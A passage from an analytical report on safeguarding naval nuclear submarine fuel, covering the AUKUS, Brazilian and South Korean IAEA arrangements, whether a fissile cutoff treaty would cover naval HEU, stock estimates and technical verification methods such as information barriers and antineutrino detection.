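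The partners reply that the Australian fuel would be unusually hard to divert. Opening a welded power unit would be complex and highly visible, and would leave the submarine unusable. The fuel would then need chemical processing before anyone could use it in a weapon. Australia has no plant that could do this and says it will not seek one. The IAEA can use Australia's additional protocol to check that none exists.

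This is a good answer to the fear of secret diversion while a submarine is in service. Nobody can remove uranium from a unit that remains closed, so inspectors may not need to know exactly how much is inside. But they must be able to verify the closure themselves.

This answer is less complete for the whole life of the fuel. Inspectors do not routinely measure American or British naval fuel, so they may have no earlier measurement of Australia's fuel to rely on. An intact weld would show that nobody had opened the unit, but not how much uranium the supplier had put in. Rauf proposes that inspectors verify the uranium's quantity and enrichment at the suppliers' plants before the units are sealed. The United States and Britain would have to admit the inspectors, although the AUKUS treaty obliges the partners to protect classified naval information, including from the IAEA. Without that first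 measurement, inspectors would find it harder to account for the uranium once a unit was opened for disposal.

Welded units also offer limited protection against breakout. A government that had openly left the NPT would no longer need to hide its work on the reactors. It would still face intense radiation from any used core and have to build a processing plant, so other governments would have some warning, though less than if they had supplied LEU.

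The partners promise that the IAEA will be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted any declared material, and that the arrangement "will not remove nuclear material from IAEA oversight". But Rauf predicts that thousands of kilograms of naval uranium in Australia, Brazil and South Korea will end up completely outside safeguards and accountability. Only the text of the arrangement can settle this disagreement, and it would have to specify what inspectors may examine, how often, and what happens if a seal is broken.

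### Who should decide the terms?

Li argues that every member state should be involved because AUKUS is a new area for safeguards and will set an important precedent, and because member states have always developed the safeguards system by consensus. He concludes that the three partners and the IAEA's staff may not interpret the rules and decide the arrangement on their own before the members agree.

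The AUKUS partners reply that the IAEA's founding statute allows it to negotiate directly and confidentially with each member. They argue that giving other governments a right to intervene would politicise technical work and set a harmful precedent of its own. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, has taken the same view of his authority, saying in May 2023 that the agency's role was "foreseen in the existing legal framework".

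Li is right that the arrangement would be new. The leaders of the three partner countries promised in March 2023 to set "the strongest precedent" for the acquisition of nuclear submarines. But Li's conclusion overstates existing law. Paragraph 14 does not mention the consent of every other member, and a consensus rule would let any one country, including China, block Australia's arrangement.

The partners' argument from past practice also has a weakness, because the IAEA has long negotiated routine safeguards in private but has never completed an Article 14 arrangement. Australia has a good reason to keep details of its reactors confidential, but it has less reason to keep other members out of a discussion of whether fuel in a shipyard or a waste store can count as being in military use, since the answer could affect them all.

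Some of the dispute is now about the Board's agenda. In November 2025 the Board discussed Australia under an item proposed by Grossi and again under one proposed by China. The partners welcomed Grossi's item but objected to China's, which they said implied that Australia had broken its obligations. Under Grossi's item, the EU (2025) noted the talks and welcomed Australia's reporting to the IAEA, and ten other countries joined its statement. Japan gave similar support in *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Kaifu, 2025).

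The exchange has since become routine. The Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 7* (2026) records that at the June 2026 meeting the partners accused China of manipulating the agenda for political purposes and denied that anyone would bypass the Board, since it would receive the finished arrangement. They repeated the denial three months later in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), issued by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO. The partners also took their case to the NPT Review Conference in New York, where they held a side event on 8 May 2026 and published a working paper on Australia's programme.

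Rauf opposes the exemption as it stands, but he does not trust the Board to fix it. He accuses the Board of politicising technical matters and failing to oversee the safeguards system. If he is right, giving the Board a larger role would not necessarily produce stricter terms.

### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil and South Korea are also negotiating with the IAEA. Neither would use weapon-grade fuel, but both plan to make their fuel at home, so inspectors would have more places to check than in Australia.

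| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of the fuel | 93% or more | Below 20% | No more than 20% |
| Source of enriched uranium | United States and Britain | Its own enrichment plants | Imports, supplier not yet named |
| Where workers make the fuel | Abroad | Brazil | South Korea |
| Additional protocol | In force | Not in force | In force |
| First submarine expected | Early 2030s | 2030s | Launch in the mid-2030s |

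Brazil's programme is much older than AUKUS, but Brazil opened talks with the IAEA soon after the AUKUS announcement, sending its request in a letter dated 10 December 2021. Brazil's safeguards agreement has four parties: Brazil, Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, a joint agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear material. Article 13 of the agreement provides for "special procedures" when a state uses safeguarded material for nuclear propulsion. The request covers prototypes as well as submarines, which matters because Brazil is building a reactor on land to test its design.

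Rauf considers Article 13 essentially the same as Australia's Article 14, but Brazil's programme would be harder to check in some ways. He expects its submarines to need refuelling every seven to ten years, or sooner. Each time, workers would open the reactor, remove used fuel and load fresh fuel from a store on shore, so the partners' argument about welded units would not apply. Inspectors would also have to confirm that Brazil's enrichment plants were not producing HEU.

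Brazil has not brought an additional protocol into force, so inspectors have weaker tools for finding undeclared plants. The IAEA therefore concludes each year only that it has seen no sign that Brazil has diverted declared nuclear material. Brazil points to the access it already gives. In a working paper for an earlier NPT Review Conference, published by the United Nations, it reported that the Director General and the head of safeguards had visited the submarine programme's facilities since 2021. It expected that further visits by inspectors would help settle the details of the special procedures.

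South Korea joined the countries seeking nuclear submarines after US President Donald Trump announced in October 2025 that it would build them at a South Korean-owned shipyard in Philadelphia. Its government now intends to develop and build them at home under a project called Jang Bogo N, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). In September 2026 Grossi told the Board that South Korea had given formal notice that it wanted to negotiate an Article 14 arrangement, as The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* reported. South Korea and the IAEA held their first technical consultation on 8 October.

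Grossi circulated his first report on the project on 9 November. He was "satisfied with the level of engagement" and found that South Korea had met its reporting obligations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. This finding answers Rauf's complaint in February that there was no evidence South Korea had officially told the IAEA of its plans.

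Rauf is also concerned about South Korea's past. In 2004 the IAEA found that the country had failed to report experiments with uranium enrichment and plutonium separation, and its Director General called this a matter of serious concern. Since 2007, however, the IAEA has concluded every year that all nuclear material in South Korea remained in peaceful activities.

South Korea plans to import enriched uranium and make the fuel itself. A fuel factory is harder to inspect than a closed reactor because inspectors have to account for uranium as it changes form and as some of it becomes scrap. South Korea may later have more sensitive plants as well, since the United States said in November 2025 it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civilian purposes. Australia's assurances depend heavily on having no such facilities.

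South Korea has a reason to accept strict checks because it depends on an outside supplier. An official at its foreign ministry told reporters that the United States would not provide nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly. Brazil, which enriches its own uranium, does not face that pressure.

China repeated its procedural objection at the Board on 18 November. Li argued that the Board and all member states should decide how the IAEA monitors South Korea's fuel, according to *미국 “IAEA-한국 핵잠 검증 협의 환영”*, a Korean-language report by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Li also called the project the second nuclear submarine partnership between a nuclear-weapon state and a state without such weapons. A US State Department spokesperson replied that the IAEA already had the authority to negotiate Article 14 arrangements.

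The South Korean case shows that China's objection no longer depends on weapon-grade fuel. Li wanted the same involvement of all member states even though South Korea plans to use LEU. The objection also does not closely follow how difficult inspection would be. Li's count leaves out Brazil, which has its own enrichment plants, has no additional protocol, and gets French help building submarines. Li may have omitted Brazil because France is not supplying its fuel, because China's rivalry is with the United States, or for both reasons.

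### Would Australia's arrangement set a precedent?

The first of two predictions in the argument from precedent is that AUKUS will encourage more countries to seek nuclear submarines. South Korea's decision came four years after the AUKUS announcement, and Rauf had also named Japan as a possible candidate. But the timing does not prove that AUKUS caused the decision. South Korea has a separate military reason, which is to track North Korean submarines that could carry ballistic missiles. AUKUS may still have made American approval easier to obtain, because the United States had already agreed to help one ally.

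The other prediction is that later applicants will demand whatever terms Australia receives. The partners now say they do not intend to impose a model on others, because each country's programme is different. Rauf sees this as a retreat, after opposition from China and other states, from their earlier claim to be setting a standard for everyone.

Later applicants could not easily claim all of Australia's terms. If the IAEA accepted limited access because Australia had welded units and no enrichment plant, a country that made its own fuel would have a weak case for the same treatment. Such a country could more easily copy Australia's procedure by negotiating in private, presenting the Board with a finished text and insisting that paragraph 14 does not allow the IAEA to judge the military need.

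Australia may not be the first country to agree terms. No country had concluded an arrangement by late November 2026, and South Korea's technical talks will continue through 2027. Rauf cites reports that Brazil's discussions had initially made more progress than Australia's. An agreement with Brazil would have to cover enrichment, fuel manufacture and refuelling. A country with its own enrichment programme, such as Iran, would therefore find it a more useful model than an agreement written for sealed reactors supplied by an ally.

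## Would a fissile cutoff treaty cover naval fuel?

Australia needs an Article 14 arrangement for its submarine fuel. But Ritchie (2015) points out in *The UK Naval Nuclear Propulsion Programme and Highly Enriched Uranium* that the five nuclear-weapon states have no legal duty to place military HEU under safeguards. Nuclear-armed states also hold nearly all of the world's HEU. Of the 1,240 tonnes that existed at the start of 2025, IPFM estimates that countries without nuclear weapons held about 4 tonnes, all under safeguards.

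A fissile cutoff would bind the nuclear-armed states, so its negotiators would have to decide whether to start inspecting naval fuel. They could exempt naval fuel from both the ban and inspections, allow its production but verify that it goes into reactors, or ban the production of highly enriched uranium (HEU) for any purpose.

### The 1995 mandate and the American position

The mandate that the Conference on Disarmament agreed in 1995 supports some kind of exemption. Harvey quotes its call for a "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable treaty" that would ban production "for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". A submarine reactor is not an explosive device, so a treaty with this wording would still allow HEU production for naval fuel.

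The word "verifiable" is harder to reconcile with an exemption. Inspectors who found a plant making uranium enriched to 93% could not tell from the uranium whether it was for a reactor or a warhead. The report that came with the mandate also left governments free to raise other questions of scope during the talks, including whether the treaty should cover existing stocks.

In September 2003 the Netherlands held an informal meeting in Geneva on naval propulsion and the proposed fissile material cutoff treaty (FMCT), which more than 45 countries attended. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spoke there, and his paper appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 1 October 2003 from the Permanent Representative of the Netherlands* (2003). Miller had asked a colleague at the US State Department what kind of treaty President George W. Bush's administration would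 accept. The colleague described one that would apply only to future production, limit verification, and allow countries to make fissile material for civil and non-explosive military purposes. The colleague added, half in jest, that the government would not allow "the FMCT tail to wag the Nuclear Navy dog". The US Navy would keep using weapon-grade uranium and would oppose intrusive checks on it.

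This account comes second-hand from an unnamed official, but American policy soon matched it. In May 2006 the United States presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament that banned production only for nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives, so production for naval fuel would have been allowed. The draft had no international inspections and left each country to monitor the others by its own means. In 2009 President Barack Obama returned the United States to supporting a verifiable treaty, but negotiations have never begun, so no government has had to settle how verification would apply to its naval fuel.

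### How much HEU navies hold and use

The newest national figures are in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Its stock tables cover unirradiated HEU, which has not yet been in a reactor. The table below adds estimates of yearly use. Those for Russia and Britain are Harvey's, from 2008.

| Country | Total unirradiated HEU, start of 2025 | Set aside for the navy | Naval use per year | HEU production |
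|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 476 tonnes | 84.7 tonnes | About 3 tonnes | Stopped in 1992 |
| Russia | 680 tonnes | None declared | About 1 tonne | Continues, but not for weapons |
| Britain | 23 tonnes | No separate figure | About 0.2 tonnes | Stopped in 1962 |
| India | 6.1 tonnes | All of it | Unknown | Continues, for submarines |

France has about 29 tonnes of HEU and China about 14, but both navies now run on LEU.

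According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Fissile material stocks*, these figures rest on official data for American and British weapon material, but most of the other military figures are outside estimates with large uncertainties. The Russian total could be 120 tonnes too high or too low, which is more than the whole American naval reserve.

The fall in the reserve gives an estimate of the American rate of use. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* page on the United States gives 121.1 tonnes for September 2013 and 84.7 tonnes for the start of 2025, a fall of 36.4 tonnes, or about 3.2 tonnes a year. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, puts the reserve at 87.5 tonnes at the end of 2023, so it fell by 2.8 tonnes in 2024. Both rates are higher than the 2.5 tonnes a year that Philippe and von Hippel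 estimated in *The Feasibility of Ending HEU Fuel Use in the U.S. Navy* (2016), and well above the 2 tonnes in Miller's paper and in Harvey. Withdrawals are not quite the same as consumption, because uranium leaves the reserve when a factory needs it for a core that may then run for decades.

Estimates for all navies together have a similar spread. *HEU Fuel Cycle Inventories and Progress on Global Minimization* (2008) gives more than 3.1 tonnes for 2007. Philippe and von Hippel put the United States at about 60% of the total, so their US figure implies a little over 4 tonnes for all navies.

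It is unclear whether Russia still makes HEU for its navy. Kristensen and Korda's tables assume that Russian naval fuel is newly produced, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* page on Russia states that production for naval reactors may have continued until the mid-2000s, and that Russia resumed making HEU in 2012 for research and breeder reactors. Russia also reprocesses its used naval fuel, so some of the uranium could return to use. The panel lists only India as making HEU for submarines today.

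### From tonnes to significant quantities

Harvey cites a 2009 IPFM estimate of 382.5 tonnes of HEU marked for naval use, including 228 tonnes of fresh fuel. He equates the total with "well over 9,000 nuclear bombs", but that number fits the fresh fuel alone. At 25 kg per bomb, the fresh fuel would be enough for 9,120 bombs and the full 382.5 tonnes for 15,300.

Both results are still too high, because a significant quantity is defined by the weight of U-235 alone, while Harvey divides the weight of all the uranium. If every tonne had been enriched to 93%, the fresh fuel would have contained about 212 tonnes of U-235, or some 8,500 significant quantities, and the total would have been about 14,200 significant quantities. Russian fuel is less enriched, which would reduce these numbers further.

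The 154.5 tonnes that were not fresh also pose less risk, because used fuel contains less U-235 and is hard to process. Much of this material is American. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Military HEU and Pu Stocks in Acknowledged NWS* (2015) put the US naval programme's holdings of mostly irradiated HEU at almost 100 tonnes.

One submarine makes the scale easier to grasp. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American think tank, estimates that Australia's eight submarines would need about 4 tonnes of HEU, or 500 kg each. At 93% enrichment, the sum for one core is:

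- 500 kg × 0.93 = 465 kg of U-235
- 465 kg ÷ 25 kg = 18.6 significant quantities

Eight cores would hold about 149 significant quantities. The think tank gives at least 160 because it, too, calculates from the total weight of the uranium rather than the weight of the U-235 alone.

For a whole navy, take the 2.8 tonnes that left the American reserve in 2024:

- 2,800 kg × 0.93 = 2,604 kg of U-235
- 2,604 kg ÷ 25 kg = about 104 significant quantities

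The United States made this uranium decades ago, but a new plant would have to produce about as much every year to keep the reserve from shrinking. India's actual production is far smaller. Its estimated stock grew by 0.4 tonnes in 2024, which at 30% enrichment contains 120 kg of U-235, or about five significant quantities. The stock estimate has a margin of error of 2.4 tonnes either way, so the yearly figure is only a rough guide.

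### Hidden diversion while the treaty is in force

If a cutoff treaty let navies make HEU without inspection, a government could record all of it as naval fuel and secretly send some to its weapons laboratories. One significant quantity, about 27 kg of weapon-grade uranium, is only 1% of what the US Navy draws in a year. Scrap and measurement errors in a fuel factory could explain a loss of that size.

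A country's incentive to cheat in this way depends on how much HEU it already has. The United States holds 361 tonnes in weapons or available for them, so another 27 kg would make no military difference and would not be worth the risk of a scandal. Russia, with around 670 tonnes, has equally little reason to cheat.

India does not have such a surplus. Its 6.1 tonnes of naval HEU, at 30% enrichment, contain about 1.8 tonnes of U-235, or 73 significant quantities. It has about 0.73 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, according to Kristensen and Korda's tables, or about 91 significant quantities at 8 kg each. India would need to enrich the naval uranium further to make compact weapons from it, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 30%. The naval stock could therefore increase India's supply of bomb material by up to four-fifths.

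Pakistan objects that a cutoff would preserve India's larger stockpile. An exemption for naval fuel would strengthen that objection. If India could keep making uninspected highly enriched uranium for submarines, Pakistan would have to worry that the gap was still growing.

### Breakout from a lawful reserve

A large fuel reserve is dangerous even if no government cheats, because its owner could openly turn it into weapons in a crisis. Inspectors might account for all the material for decades and find no violation before the government expelled them.

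If all 84.7 tonnes of the American reserve were enriched to 93%, it would contain about 79 tonnes of U-235, or some 3,150 significant quantities. That is five times the number of warheads that Kristensen and Korda estimate China has. But to turn such material into thousands more usable weapons, a country would also need factories to build the warheads and missiles or aircraft to carry them. The United States also has more than four times as much HEU in its weapons stock, outside any inspection. For now, the naval reserve therefore adds little to what the country could do in a crisis.

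The reserve would matter much more after deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. If the United States and Russia agreed to keep only a few hundred warheads each and gave up their surplus weapons material, 85 tonnes of naval HEU would become the most obvious source for rebuilding an arsenal. Supporters of a cutoff see it as a step towards disarmament, so they have reason to plan for this.

Limiting the size of reserves would help, but at the present rate of use, even five years' supply for the US Navy is 14 tonnes, which contains about 520 significant quantities. A navy that uses lifetime cores might also argue for a larger reserve, because it must be sure of having fuel for submarines it has not yet designed.

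### Leaving naval fuel uninspected

In 2003 and 2006, the US government preferred to leave naval fuel outside the ban and uninspected. Some participants at the 2003 meeting defended this position, arguing that a comprehensive safeguards system would be virtually impossible because submarines spend most of their time at sea and their design and fuel composition are highly classified.

Secrecy is a good reason to keep inspectors away from a naval reactor, but a weaker reason to keep them away from stored uranium that has not yet been made into fuel, because bulk material reveals much less about how a submarine performs. Inspectors could therefore examine most of the American reserve with less risk to naval secrets than if they examined reactor cores.

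A better argument for this option is that inspections would achieve little at first. There is not much point in guarding 85 tonnes of naval HEU if the same government keeps 361 tonnes for weapons and may lawfully use it. But this applies to the United States and Russia, not to India, and the argument becomes weaker as arsenals shrink.

Rauf told the same meeting that leaving out naval propulsion would create an important gap in safeguards. The exemption would also make the rest of the treaty harder to police. Inspectors look for traces of hidden enrichment in environmental samples. If a country may make HEU for its navy without inspection, it could attribute such traces to naval work, and inspectors would have no means of checking.

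Philippe and von Hippel argue that a country without nuclear weapons could point to American, British, Russian and Indian practice to justify making its own HEU for submarines. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation did so before the country's 2013 election, when the dispute over Iranian enrichment was at its height.

### Permitting naval fuel under inspection

IPFM proposes a compromise in which, as Harvey describes it, HEU made or earmarked for naval use would stay under IAEA safeguards until a navy needed it. The government would then tell the IAEA exactly how much it was withdrawing and for which ship, and inspectors would confirm, without seeing the design, that this amount went into the fuel. The panel built on this approach in a 2009 draft treaty, which would also forbid governments to make weapons from material declared for military reactors.

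Miller thought that credible procedures of this kind should be possible, but warned that "the devil is in the details". Ritchie wants Britain to study how it could open its own naval fuel cycle to safeguards. He considers this more realistic than a legal ban on naval HEU or a voluntary phase-out, whose political prospects he calls "slim, at best". Harvey also mentions a scheme by Robert Einhorn in which governments would voluntarily let others monitor their naval HEU. Its checks could be less rigorous because they would be used to build confidence, not to enforce a treaty.

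The main weakness of inspected production is that its effect depends on whether the treaty covers existing stocks. The panel's model includes material already earmarked for navies, but Miller reported that the United States wanted the treaty to apply only to future production. Such a treaty would exempt the 84.7-tonne reserve from inspection. That reserve could fuel the US Navy for nearly thirty years at the present rate, so inspectors might have no American naval HEU to check until the 2050s.

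India would come under inspection immediately, because it is still making its fuel. The same rule would formally apply to both countries, but in practice it would affect only India, which could fairly ask whether this is the "non-discriminatory" treaty the mandate promised. Bringing naval reserves under safeguards from the start would remove the imbalance. But it would also require the United States to accept checks on old stocks, and Pakistan has blocked the talks over the issue of stocks.

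### Ending HEU production for every purpose

A ban on all HEU production would be simpler to enforce, because any newly made HEU would be a violation whatever its owner said it was for. Philippe and von Hippel expect a cutoff would be much easier to verify if navies had no HEU to divert. Harvey thinks a global ban on HEU would require all naval reactors to switch to LEU.

Kuperman (2015), in *Phasing Out Highly Enriched Uranium Fuel in Naval Propulsion*, adds two reasons to switch to LEU. A government that diverted LEU from its submarines would still have to enrich it secretly, which gives others another chance to detect the diversion. The switch would also remove a target for thieves and terrorists. Kuperman thinks the risk of theft is greatest before the fuel goes into a reactor, while workers make, move and store it.

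Navies object that LEU would mean larger reactors or more refuelling, and conversion would take decades even if they agreed. HEU also has civilian users. Kuperman estimated in 2015 that research reactors needed 750 kg of fresh HEU a year, Russian icebreakers 150 kg and medical isotope production 50 kg. Russia also makes HEU for breeder reactors and supplies such fuel to China. A complete ban would therefore need civilian users' consent, or exceptions for them that would complicate the rule.

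Navies could still use existing HEU after production ended, however, so a treaty would have less effect on countries with access to large stocks. The United States could keep fuelling its submarines from the reserve until the 2050s, and then from the HEU it now holds for weapons. At 3 tonnes a year, even a quarter of the weapons stock would last another thirty years. Britain stopped making HEU in 1962 and has since obtained it from the United States. Russia has hundreds of tonnes to draw on. Miller made the same point in 2003, when the US Navy claimed to have enough HEU for "many decades".

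India has no comparable stock. Once its few tonnes ran out, it would have to stop building submarines of its present type or convert them to LEU. Kuperman suggests that conversion might be feasible because Indian fuel has a fairly low enrichment and the reactors already need regular refuelling. But India would be hard to persuade to accept a ban that forced it to redesign its reactors while leaving the American fleet unaffected for a generation. The countries with the largest stocks could make the ban fairer by placing their naval reserves under safeguards or by converting their own new submarines to LEU.

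### American plans to make naval HEU again

The United States has made no HEU since 1992, but it is preparing for when its Cold War uranium runs out. According to Kristensen and Korda's tables, the Department of Energy awarded a contract in September 2025 for the Domestic Uranium Enrichment Centrifuge Experiment. This pilot plant would make HEU for naval reactors and LEU for producing tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear warheads. It could not yet supply the whole fleet, but the contract shows that the country wants to be able to make HEU again.

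If the reserve keeps falling by 2.8 to 3.2 tonnes a year, it will run out between about 2051 and 2055, or later if the government transfers more uranium from the weapons stock. Enrichment plants take many years to plan and build, so a decision on a full-size plant would have to come well before then. Philippe and von Hippel pointed out in 2016 that once the reserve ran out, the Navy would need a special plant to make either HEU or LEU enriched to 19.75%, just below the HEU threshold. France avoids this expense because its submarines use fuel enriched to about the same level as commercial reactor fuel.

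A treaty that ended all HEU production would burden the United States less before it builds such a plant than afterwards, when it would have to shut down or convert a working facility. If production resumed under a treaty that permitted it, inspection would be difficult. The pilot plant is meant to serve both the weapons programme and the navy, and the treaty Miller's colleague described would allow both kinds of work. Enrichment equipment that makes LEU for tritium production could also make HEU, so inspectors would need regular access to the plant to know how much HEU it had made. They would then have to follow that material to the fuel factory.

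## Could naval fuel be checked without revealing submarine secrets?

Inspectors can measure uranium at an enrichment plant with little risk to a navy's secrets, because the uranium does not yet reveal the fuel's design. It then goes through a fuel factory and a shipyard, spends years or decades in a submarine, and comes out as radioactive used fuel. Inspectors could measure or seal it at most of these stages without learning how the reactor works. While the fuel is inside the submarine, they could confirm that a reactor is present and has run, but they would have no good way to measure how much uranium the reactor holds.

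Two proposals cover the fuel's whole route. *The Nonproliferation and Disarmament Challenges of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Shea, 2017), written for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research and advocacy group, made 18 recommendations. Thomas Shea had worked in the IAEA's safeguards department for nearly 25 years. *All hands on deck* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2018) proposed a standard protocol that any country, with or without nuclear weapons, could sign as a legal supplement to its safeguards agreement.

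### Enrichment and release of the uranium

Shea wants countries without nuclear weapons to declare the total amount and enrichment of the uranium in their naval fuel, and the IAEA to verify both. Reddie and Goldblum also see little danger in revealing the enrichment. They cite the physicist Sébastien Philippe, who judged that enrichment "gives little indication of the actual tactical performance" of a submarine's propulsion. They therefore put it in the least sensitive of their three categories.

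Under IPFM's compromise, a government would tell inspectors how much HEU it was withdrawing and for which ship. This could work one core at a time. Suppose a core needs 500 kg of uranium enriched to 93%. Inspectors might release 520 kg, because manufacturing leaves scrap. Before they released uranium for another core, the factory would have to show them a finished core containing 500 kg and return the other 20 kg as scrap and waste. The country would still have about 19 significant quantities outside routine safeguards during production, but not an unmonitored reserve for a whole fleet.

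A government might overstate how much uranium a core needs, and the IAEA cannot judge the reactor's design under paragraph 14. But the extra uranium would have to appear in the finished core or in the scrap, so measuring both would remove most of the benefit of overstating.

These checks would not find uranium from a secret enrichment plant, so Shea's first recommendation is that any country seeking nuclear submarines have an additional protocol in force. A declared plant also needs frequent inspection because its operators could reconfigure it. In Lobner and colleagues' collection, von Hippel estimates that Brazil's civilian plant, as it stood in late 2016, could have made enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about a month.

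### The fuel factory

Enriched uranium reaches the factory as a pure compound, such as uranium oxide or uranium hexafluoride. Workers convert it to the form the fuel needs, shape it into plates or pellets, and assemble these into fuel elements or a complete core. They recycle most of the scrap.

At an ordinary factory, inspectors compare the records with the material about once a year. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is rarely zero because every measurement has error. If a factory made five cores a year from 2,500 kg of weapon-grade uranium, an overall error of 1% would be 25 kg, which contains about 23 kg of U-235, or nearly one significant quantity. A thief could try to keep the losses within that margin. The material would also be easy to carry and hide, since 27 kg of uranium metal fills less than a litre and a half, and a layer of lead can block the weak radiation from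 HEU.

The navy would want to hide the fuel's shape, composition and metal cladding. Reddie and Goldblum explain that a submarine's ability to manoeuvre depends partly on how quickly its reactor can change power, and that the fuel must withstand the resulting swings in temperature. An engineer who knew the fuel's design could therefore estimate some of the submarine's limits.

Shea would begin with normal safeguards and restrict them only where the state has a legitimate secret. Inspectors would examine as much of the factory's uranium as possible at least once a year, and the factory would process its scrap into a form they could measure. A government that classified most of the factory could leave inspectors with little uranium to count, and Shea concedes that the restrictions might make ordinary accounting impossible.

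Von Hippel describes another method, based partly on Philippe's work, that treats the factory as a closed box. Inspectors would measure the uranium going in and use seals, cameras and similar equipment to make sure none left without their knowledge. After each production run, they would check inside the factory for undeclared uranium. They would not need to watch the fuel being made, but they would have to cover every exit and would still need a way to measure the finished fuel.

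### Measuring a core without seeing its design

Under the scheme von Hippel describes, finished fuel would leave the factory in a sealed container that hid its shape. Inspectors would monitor the container from outside until workers loaded the fuel into a submarine. The inspectors would then seal the reactor's pressure vessel and the refuelling hatch in a way that would reveal any later opening. As with Australia's welded units, they would need to measure the uranium before they sealed it in.

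Shea proposes that inspectors measure the total uranium and the U-235 in each finished core with the IAEA's usual non-destructive methods, which rely on radiation and leave the fuel intact. They would work under managed access, which lets the host hide secrets as long as inspectors can still check what they need to. The host might cover the core or limit where inspectors could place their instruments. But a thick piece of uranium absorbs most of the gamma rays from its own U-235, so a reading from outside mainly reflects the surface. Neutrons penetrate further, but a detailed neutron measurement could reveal the internal layout the navy wants to hide.

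An information barrier is meant to solve this problem by putting the detector in a closed system that reports only a simple result, such as whether an object contains the declared material. The host must be confident that the equipment does not store or leak the detailed data, and the inspector must be confident that the host has not rigged it to confirm a false declaration.

Physicists have worked on such methods mainly for nuclear warheads. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) sent fast neutrons through objects and recorded the result without electronics, using detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. They tested a scheme in which the host secretly preloads the detectors with the reverse of the pattern that a genuine object would produce. If the object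 matches, the two patterns add up to a uniform count that reveals nothing about the design. A different object leaves a visible discrepancy.

Other experiments identify materials by their isotopes. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, so the energies of the neutrons that pass through an object give information about its composition. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed experimentally that this method could work with data that the apparatus had physically encrypted.

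*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* describes the newest experiment, from May 2026. Simple analogue circuits act as a barrier by recording only selected parts of the neutrons' arrival times, which depend on the neutrons' energies. The equipment distinguished a fake made of depleted uranium from an HEU object without revealing anything else about the isotopes. Using analogue parts matters because nobody can yet inspect every microscopic component of a digital chip. The researchers still want to test more representative objects.

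None of these experiments used a naval reactor core, which is larger than a warhead component and may contain other materials that absorb neutrons. A comparison also requires a reference object that both sides accept as genuine, and a match does not show how much uranium the two objects contain. Inspectors might establish a reference by following a known quantity of uranium through the closed factory into one core, and then compare later cores of the same design with it. If someone diverted uranium from the reference core, every later core would be compared with one that held less uranium than inspectors believed.

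Reddie and Goldblum judged in 2018 that information barriers and similar methods were not ready for use in treaties. The 2026 experiment is progress on distinguishing HEU from depleted uranium, but it did not measure a declared quantity of fuel, which a naval agreement would require.

### Years at sea

A government could load a dummy core, keep the real one for weapons and run the submarine on another power source. It could also remove the fuel between patrols. Inspectors can guard against both by confirming that the submarine runs on a reactor.

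Shea suggests two checks. In one, an inspector holds a portable neutron detector near the reactor while the submarine's commander raises and lowers the power on request. If the reading follows the changes, the reactor is working. Inspectors already use this method at research reactors, but another nuclear submarine at the same pier could distort the reading. The other check uses tabs of a metal such as titanium or hafnium, placed in a sealed enclosure beside the reactor. Neutrons make the metal radioactive, so laboratory analysis can show whether the reactor has produced a significant amount of energy. An inspector has to go aboard to replace the tabs, and the measurement may also reveal how hard the navy has used its submarine.

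Inspectors might not need to board a submarine if they could detect antineutrinos from its reactor. Reactors emit these particles in vast numbers, and they pass almost unhindered through a hull, water and concrete. Cogswell and Huber (2021), in *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors*, modelled a detector placed below a submarine in port. The reactor would be off, but two radioactive fission products, cerium-144 and ruthenium-106, would still be decaying and emitting antineutrinos. Their atoms last 411 and 536 days on average, long enough for a signal to remain after a patrol.

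Their model submarine has a 150-megawatt reactor and a top speed of 35 knots. The power it needs rises with the cube of its speed, so at 22 knots it uses about a quarter of its full power ((22/35)³). It spends four months at sea and then two in port. After the first patrol with a new core, a one-tonne detector five metres from the reactor would record about 108 antineutrinos in two months, against a background of about 25 false events. The physicists wanted a 90% chance of detecting that a reactor was missing and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. A detector of about 100 kg would meet both requirements, although it would record only about 11 antineutrinos.

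The strength of the signal would also reveal roughly how much energy the submarine had used, and so something about how far it had travelled. Cogswell and Huber would let the navy hide this by placing the detector at a secret distance between 5 and 7.1 metres. The signal falls with the square of the distance, so it is about twice as strong at 5 metres as at 7.1. Inspectors therefore could not tell whether a submarine had used a given amount of energy and been measured at 5 metres, or used twice as much and been measured at 7.1.

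A submarine in the next berth could imitate the signal of a missing reactor. Ruling this out would require a detector of one to two tonnes at each berth. A fleet could instead use a single one-tonne detector at an isolated berth. The measurement there would take about six days after a core's first patrol and about one day after its third.

A detector of around ten tonnes might also check the enrichment. LEU fuel contains more U-238, some of which turns into plutonium in the reactor. Fission of plutonium produces about ten times as much ruthenium-106 as fission of U-235, but about two-thirds as much cerium-144, so the ratio of the two isotopes' signals would help distinguish an LEU core from an HEU one.

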